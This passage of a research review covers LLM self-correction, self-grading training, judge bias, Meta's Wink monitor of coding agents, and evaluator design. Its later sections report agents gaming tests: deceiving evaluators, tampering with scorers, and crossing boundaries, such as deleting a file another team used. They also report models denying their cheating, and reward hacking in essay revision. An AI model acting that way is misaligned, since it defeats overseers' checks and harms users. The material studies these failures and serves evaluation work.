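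### Self-correction loops in 2023 and 2024

Early enthusiasm for self-correction came partly from experiments that used the answer key. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated several of these experiments with and without the key in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again. In one condition, the experimenters stopped the loop as soon as the model's answer matched the key. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

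| Model and benchmark | First answer | One review | Two reviews | Answer key stops the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without the key, accuracy fell in every row. A little arithmetic shows how easily this can happen. If a share A of the first answers is right, and a review spoils a share *c* of the right ones and fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones, accuracy rises only if

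(1 − A) × *f* > A × *c*.

At GPT-4's starting accuracy of 95.5 per cent, review raises accuracy only if *f*, the share of wrong answers it fixes, is more than 21 times *c*, the share of right answers it spoils. A review that spoiled just 2 per cent of the right answers would have to fix over 42 per cent of the wrong ones to break even. With the answer key, *c* is zero, which is why the last column looks so much better.

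Huang and colleagues also tested debate, in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers. With nine answers per question, debate scored 83.0 per cent on GSM8K, while a simple majority vote scored 88.2 per cent. On a constrained writing task, earlier researchers had reported that self-correction raised scores from 44.0 to 67.0, but much of that gain came from a weak first prompt. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements fully at the start, the first answers scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

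A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself improves its answers on general tasks. It did help on some tasks, because their answers, such as lists of names, split into parts that are easier to check separately. The survey also found that self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning.

Essay writing has no fixed correct answer that a revision could replace with a wrong one, but it can fail in a different way. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had one model act as both author and judge of 23 college application essays. The judge gave scores and advice, the author rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Three people with a background in the humanities scored each version using the same rubric. They read one version at a time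 and never saw two versions of the same essay.

When GPT-3.5 was both writer and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, and the human scores had fallen by the last version. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both the human raters and the judge saw continued improvement. No training took place, so the reward hacking happened only through the text of the conversation.

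Much of the problem came from the shared conversation. When a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier exchanges, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was also no longer statistically significant when author and judge saw different amounts of the history. With only 23 essays in each condition, a smaller gap could have gone undetected. Still, starting the judge in a new conversation is an easy precaution.

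### What newer models have changed

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in the essay experiment, and human scores rose as it revised the essays. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which often check and revise their work before giving an answer. Huang and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model can catch an arithmetic mistake.

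Newer models can also improve their work over several drafts without any feedback, as Qwen3.6 did in the programming experiments by Deng and colleagues. In those experiments, however, the official tests determined which draft counted, so the model did not have to choose the best one.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 judged programs far more accurately than most of the other models, but it was most likely to accept a failed program when it had written the program itself. A newer model leaves fewer errors for a self-grading loop to fix, and these results suggest that the remaining errors may be harder for the same model to find.

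### Training on the model's own majority vote

When there is no answer key, developers can have a model answer a question many times, treat its most common answer as correct, and reward every answer that matches. Other methods reward answers that the model gives with high confidence. Both kinds of reward come entirely from the model being trained.

The early gains can be large. Gupta and Joshi report that majority-vote training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on the competition problems of AIME 2024. In the same study, only 37 per cent of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92 per cent of the rewards were. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers to a question, and only two of them match. Those two count as the majority answer and earn a false reward, but the other eight correctly earn nothing, so 80 per cent of the rewards are right.

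Training then makes the rewarded answer more common. If all ten answers eventually give the same wrong number, they all earn the reward, and the model gets a perfect score on its own measure despite being wrong every time.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that methods in which a model grades its own output all sharpen the preferences the model already has. Sharpening helps if the model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and scatters the rest over many wrong ones. But if it gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent, sharpening removes the right answer. In the paper's experiments, every method first improved the model and then made it worse. The timing depended more on how well the model's initial confidence matched its correctness than on the details of the method.

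Gupta and Joshi give figures for the decline. Even in the most stable settings that He and colleagues tried, training collapsed within about 1,000 steps. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In a run from another study, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent while the reward again rose.

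Average accuracy can hide the damage for a while. Across three models in another study, training eliminated correct answers to 21.6 per cent of the problems and produced new ones for only 0.7 per cent, yet average accuracy held steady or rose. Presumably the models became more consistent on problems they already tended to solve, while their rare correct answers to other problems disappeared.

He et al. found that training on a small dataset avoided collapse even when every initial majority answer was wrong, which makes the method useful for adapting a model to a limited set of test questions. They also propose using the training step at which collapse occurs to measure how good the model's initial preferences are, and so to predict how much the model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning.

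### Longer reasoning by the judge

Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before voting. Models trained to produce long reasoning did best. However, when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, the benefit of step-by-step prompting was inconsistent, and self-preference tended to rise for the Qwen judges.

Pombal and colleagues varied how much two commercial models reasoned. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 84 per cent of criteria correctly at its default setting and 92 per cent at every higher setting, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, with no clear trend.

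These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues measured an error rate and Pombal and colleagues measured a ratio of two rates. Suppose longer reasoning cuts a judge's false passes from 20 to 8 per cent for other models' answers and from 20 to 13 per cent for its own. The ratio rises from 1 to about 1.6, although the judge catches more errors in its own work. Longer reasoning would then help a self-grading loop but make comparisons between models less fair.

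### A judge from another model family

A judge from a different family at least avoids direct self-preference. It may also contain knowledge that the generator lacks. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones and found larger gains when the two made different mistakes. Differences in accuracy explained part of this relationship, but a weaker one remained after they controlled for accuracy.

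Panels of judges help less than their size suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. If all pairs of votes are equally correlated, a standard formula gives the effective number of independent votes as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation between any two. With a correlation of 0.44, nine votes are equivalent to about two independent ones.

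Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five judges, each from a different model family, that decided by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, the panel reduced GPT-5's advantage from a ratio of 20.2 to 4.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, the changes were not statistically significant. On tests that every program had failed, where the only correct verdict was "fail", the judges still agreed with one another more than expected by chance, so they must have passed some of the same failed programs.

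It is unclear which panels work best. Pombal and colleagues analysed 2,497 possible panels and emphasise the quality of the judges over the variety of model families. But they related each panel's make-up to the average bias of its members, not to the bias of the panel's majority vote. For now, a developer can learn more by measuring how often a proposed judge catches the generator's errors than by counting the model families on a panel.

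### A small share of outside checks

The most effective remedy in these studies is information from a source other than a language model. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the system tested each majority answer with the proof checker Lean before using it as a training label. The trained model averaged 35.40 per cent on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 per cent when trained with the true answers. Two other models gave similar results.

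In another experiment, trusted labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse when the system selected which problems received them, but not when it chose the problems at random. If a quarter of the majority answers are wrong, random labels for 20 problems in every 100 will correct only about 5 of the 25 wrong answers.

An outside check does not have to be very accurate to help, if the system uses it to weight votes rather than to discard answers. In one experiment, a tool-based verifier's approvals were right only 25 to 39 per cent of the time. Training still beat the plain majority vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark when the verdicts only gave some votes more weight, but results got worse when the system discarded every answer the verifier rejected.

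Checking the answers most likely to be wrong helps repair a loop, but measuring how well the loop performs requires a random sample, because targeted checks overrepresent doubtful cases. In the opening example, the self-grading loop accepted 100 answers, 15 of them wrong. A person who checked 20 of the 100 at random would have about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

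## Reports from systems in use

Companies that run language models for real users have no answer key for most requests, and their users, tasks and models keep changing. Their reports can show whether feedback helps in everyday work, but most are engineering accounts rather than experiments.

### How Meta categorised its coding agents' failures

The most detailed report comes from Meta, where thousands of developers use a coding agent in their code editor. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors the agent while it works and sends it a written correction when it goes wrong.

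Developers can mark the agent's work with "Like" or "Dislike", and the researchers built the taxonomy by reading hundreds of disliked traces to see what had annoyed people. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 look for the same problems in about 42,800 randomly sampled traces from five weeks of use.

| Misbehaviour | Example | Share of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Not following instructions | Ignores a limit the user set | 15.95% |
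| Tool call failure | Keeps calling a tool with invalid arguments | 14.02% |
| Unrequested changes | Edits files unrelated to the request | 6.62% |
| Infinite loop | Reads the same unchanged file again and again | 5.21% |
| At least one of these | – | 29.2% |

The random sample matters because disliked traces alone can't be used to estimate how common a problem is. The percentages are still approximate, because the researchers required only that at least 80 per cent of the classifier's detections be right, and they do not report how many misbehaviours it missed. Starting from complaints also favours failures that users notice, and the taxonomy has no category for code that follows the instructions but contains a hidden bug.

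### How a correction reaches the agent

At regular intervals (every five steps in one experiment), Wink sends the trace so far to a separate observer model. The observer checks the trace for any of the misbehaviours and, if it finds one, names the category. Wink then writes a short list of things to do and avoid and inserts it into the agent's conversation, hidden from the developer.

In one case, a developer asked the agent to review code with a particular tool on its "thorough" setting. The agent started collecting and reading the changes itself. Wink sent it a correction to call the tool as requested, and it did.

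The agent keeps working while the observer reads, so the check doesn't slow it down, but a correction can arrive late. Nanda and colleagues saw cases in which the agent had already recovered by the time the correction came.

### What the live test measured

For 15 days, Meta split its live traffic in half and switched Wink on for one half only.

| Measure | Relative change with Wink | p-value |
|---|---|---|
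| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% | 0.0096 |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Engineer interventions per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Agent's running time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

These effects are small. The share of failed tool calls fell from 5.29 to 5.07 per cent, or about two calls in every thousand. But the averages include the many sessions in which Wink found nothing to correct, so the effect on corrected sessions was presumably larger. The split is the report's main strength, because a busy week or a change elsewhere in the product would have affected both halves.

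The test did not measure whether the agent's code was correct. An agent that stops early also uses fewer tokens, and stopping early caused 22 per cent of the unsuccessful corrections the researchers read. The test also had no placebo, so a generic reminder to reread the request might have worked as well as a diagnosis naming the misbehaviour.

In a separate experiment, the observer ran on two groups but sent corrections to only one. It found misbehaviour in 18.61 per cent of 3,864 checks without corrections and 15.14 per cent of 4,168 checks with them. Nanda and colleagues give a p-value of 0.00003, which assumes that the checks were independent. But the checks came from only 711 and 759 traces, and an agent stuck in a loop at one check may well be stuck at the next. If all the checks in a trace gave the same result, the difference would be about 1.8 standard errors and would not be significant.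 The strength of the evidence is somewhere between these two cases.

### The 90 per cent recovery rate

The paper's most prominent claim is that Wink resolves 90 per cent of the misbehaviours that need a single correction. This figure comes from an LLM judge that checked, from up to 15 steps after each correction, whether the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was making progress. The judge classed 90.9 per cent of the 5,194 traces with one correction as recovered, and 79.1 per cent of the 5,360 with several.

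Separating the two groups makes the first group's recovery rate look higher, because when a correction fails, Wink is likely to send another, which moves the trace into the second group. The combined rate is 84.9 per cent. The researchers checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand and found that about 86 per cent of the recoveries they checked were real. If that holds for the rest, about 73 per cent of the traces truly recovered, plus any that the judge missed because it counted unclear cases as failures.

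More importantly, nobody knows how many of these agents would have recovered anyway. In the experiment where the observer ran on both groups, corrections reduced the misbehaviour rate by only about a fifth. The rate could not have fallen to zero, because the observer must detect a misbehaviour before Wink can correct it, but such a modest reduction suggests that many agents recover by themselves.

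The agent ignored the advice in 37 per cent of the failed corrections that the researchers read, which was the most common reason for failure. Others failed because of faults in the editor or tools, which no advice to the agent could have fixed.

### IT agents and untested fixes

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied the MAST taxonomy to 310 runs on ITBench, a benchmark in which agents diagnose faults in cloud computing systems. The environments were realistic, but the runs did not involve live incidents.

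| Model | Runs | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

The researchers compared failed runs with successful ones. This was essential because it showed that Kimi K2 repeated steps in over 90 per cent of its successful runs. Repeating a step can be useful, as when an engineer checks the same measurement several times after applying a fix, so a developer who tried to eliminate repetition might have made the agent worse.

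Incorrect verification, in which an agent wrongly concludes that it has succeeded, was 52 per cent more common in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues recommend ending a run only when a tool confirms success, for example by showing that an alert has cleared. They also recommend placing stopping rules and loop detectors outside the model, and having the agent ask for clarification or limit itself to reading data when a request is ambiguous.

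None of these fixes was tested on ITBench. The improvements the article cites, up to 15.6 per cent from better prompts and up to 53 per cent from structural changes, come from earlier work with MAST and concern lost memory and failure to stop. Gemini's main problem was instead verification, so the article's claim that prompt changes would not help Gemini much is conjecture.

Incorrect verification is also linked to failure partly by definition, because an agent that confidently submits a wrong diagnosis has almost always verified it badly. Requiring confirmation would stop the agent from submitting the wrong answer but would not give it the right one. The article lists incorrect verification as fatal in one place and recoverable in another.

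### Reading traces and counting failures

Many practitioners use a simpler routine called error analysis. Husain and Shankar (2025) describe it in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* as follows.

1. Collect traces of real use, or write synthetic requests if there are none yet.
2. Have someone who knows the subject read at least 30 traces and write free-form notes, concentrating on the first failure in each.
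3. Group the notes into failure categories and count them.
4. Have an agent search for further examples, accept or reject its suggestions, and continue until new traces stop changing the categories. A varied pool of about 100 traces is usually enough to work with.

Developers then typically start with the commonest category.

Thirty traces are enough to find common failures but not rare ones. A failure that occurs in 3 per cent of sessions has a 40 per cent chance of being absent from 30 random traces, and about a 5 per cent chance of being absent from 100. Step 4 improves the search but inflates the counts, because an agent looking for known failures will find more of them than a random sample would contain. Meta avoids this problem by finding categories in complaints and then measuring them on random traffic.

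The most common failure isn't always the one most worth fixing. In the running example, length failures outnumber factual errors by 22 to 17, but a notice that is three words too long does little harm, while a wrong reopening date sends people to a closed library.

Husain and Shankar support the routine with examples rather than a controlled comparison. Wink is perhaps the best field evidence for it, because Meta's researchers read traces, named the failures, built corrections for them and measured a small benefit. But Meta had no comparison team that built corrections without reading the traces, so the test cannot show how much the reading contributed.

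### Separating the builder from the evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published an account by its engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran of agents that build whole applications over several hours. He found that an agent asked to assess its own work tended to praise it, even when it was plainly mediocre. His solution used three agents: a planner to expand a short request into a specification, a generator to write the code, and an evaluator to test the result.

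The evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would, checked it against criteria agreed before the generator began, and reported any faults. One stage of the work had 27 criteria. If the application fell below the threshold on any of the main grades, such as functionality, the generator had to try again.

Separating the evaluator from the generator was not enough by itself, because in early runs the evaluator identified real problems and then generated reasons to approve the work anyway. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and rewrote its prompt. He repeated this several times before its grading seemed reasonable. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

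He then gave the same one-sentence request for a game-making program to a single agent and to the full system. The game in the single agent's program did not respond to the controls. The game in the full system's program was playable, although he could not get past one wall. But the full system cost over 20 times as much, so the single agent could have made about 20 attempts for the same money. The full system's planner had also given the generator a much more detailed specification. One run of each system, judged by the person who built them, can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

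The account is more persuasive about when an evaluator is unnecessary, because Rajasekaran was reporting evidence against his own design. With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, he limited the evaluator to checking completed builds and concluded that it was a waste of money on tasks the generator could already do reliably. On a harder task, building a music production program, the evaluator still found that the record button did not record anything.

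His work on web design also produced a result like that of the FINEST experiment. He gave both agents the grading criteria, and even the first drafts, written before the evaluator gave any feedback, were better than drafts written without the criteria.

### How often different models cheat

A separate evaluator is still vulnerable if the generator tries to fool it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. The highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

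Faisal reports that the definition of cheating includes deceiving an evaluator, tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was using.

The margins of error are wide enough that small differences between the best models may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, with an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But margins of that size cannot explain a gap of 62 points. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. It says it pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

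The results suggest that an evaluator that works well with one model may not be safe to use with another, even one from the same company. They do not show what would happen if a developer trained these models against a faulty evaluator, since a model that rarely cheats at first could still learn to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' actions in one security incident seemed aimed mainly at learning how they were scored.

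Developers can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. In experiments by the UK government's AI Security Institute, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

### What most reports leave out

Most reports lack a comparison group. Without one, a team that switched models in the same month that it introduced a correction system could credit the system with an improvement that came from the new model. In Meta's data, failures to follow instructions occurred in 18.7 per cent of traces with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.2 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5, a relative drop of 29 per cent.

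Few teams keep the evaluator fixed. Rajasekaran had good reason to make his stricter, but a stricter evaluator can lower scores even while the work improves. A team can keep scores comparable by saving its old outputs and regrading them with the latest evaluator. Wink's live test was less affected by this problem because it counted tokens and failed tool calls, which don't depend on a judge's opinion.

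Held-out tasks are easier to get in live use than on a benchmark because users supply new ones every day. A team only has to set some aside and not use them to adjust the system. Reports based on a few chosen demonstrations lose this advantage.

A company with a system like Wink could fill much of the gap by running a randomised test. Each time the observer finds a misbehaviour, the system would randomly send a specific correction, a generic reminder or nothing. Comparing recovery rates would show how many agents recover without help and whether specific corrections work better than generic reminders. Publishing the logs would let outsiders check the result, as He did with the Darwin Gödel Machine.
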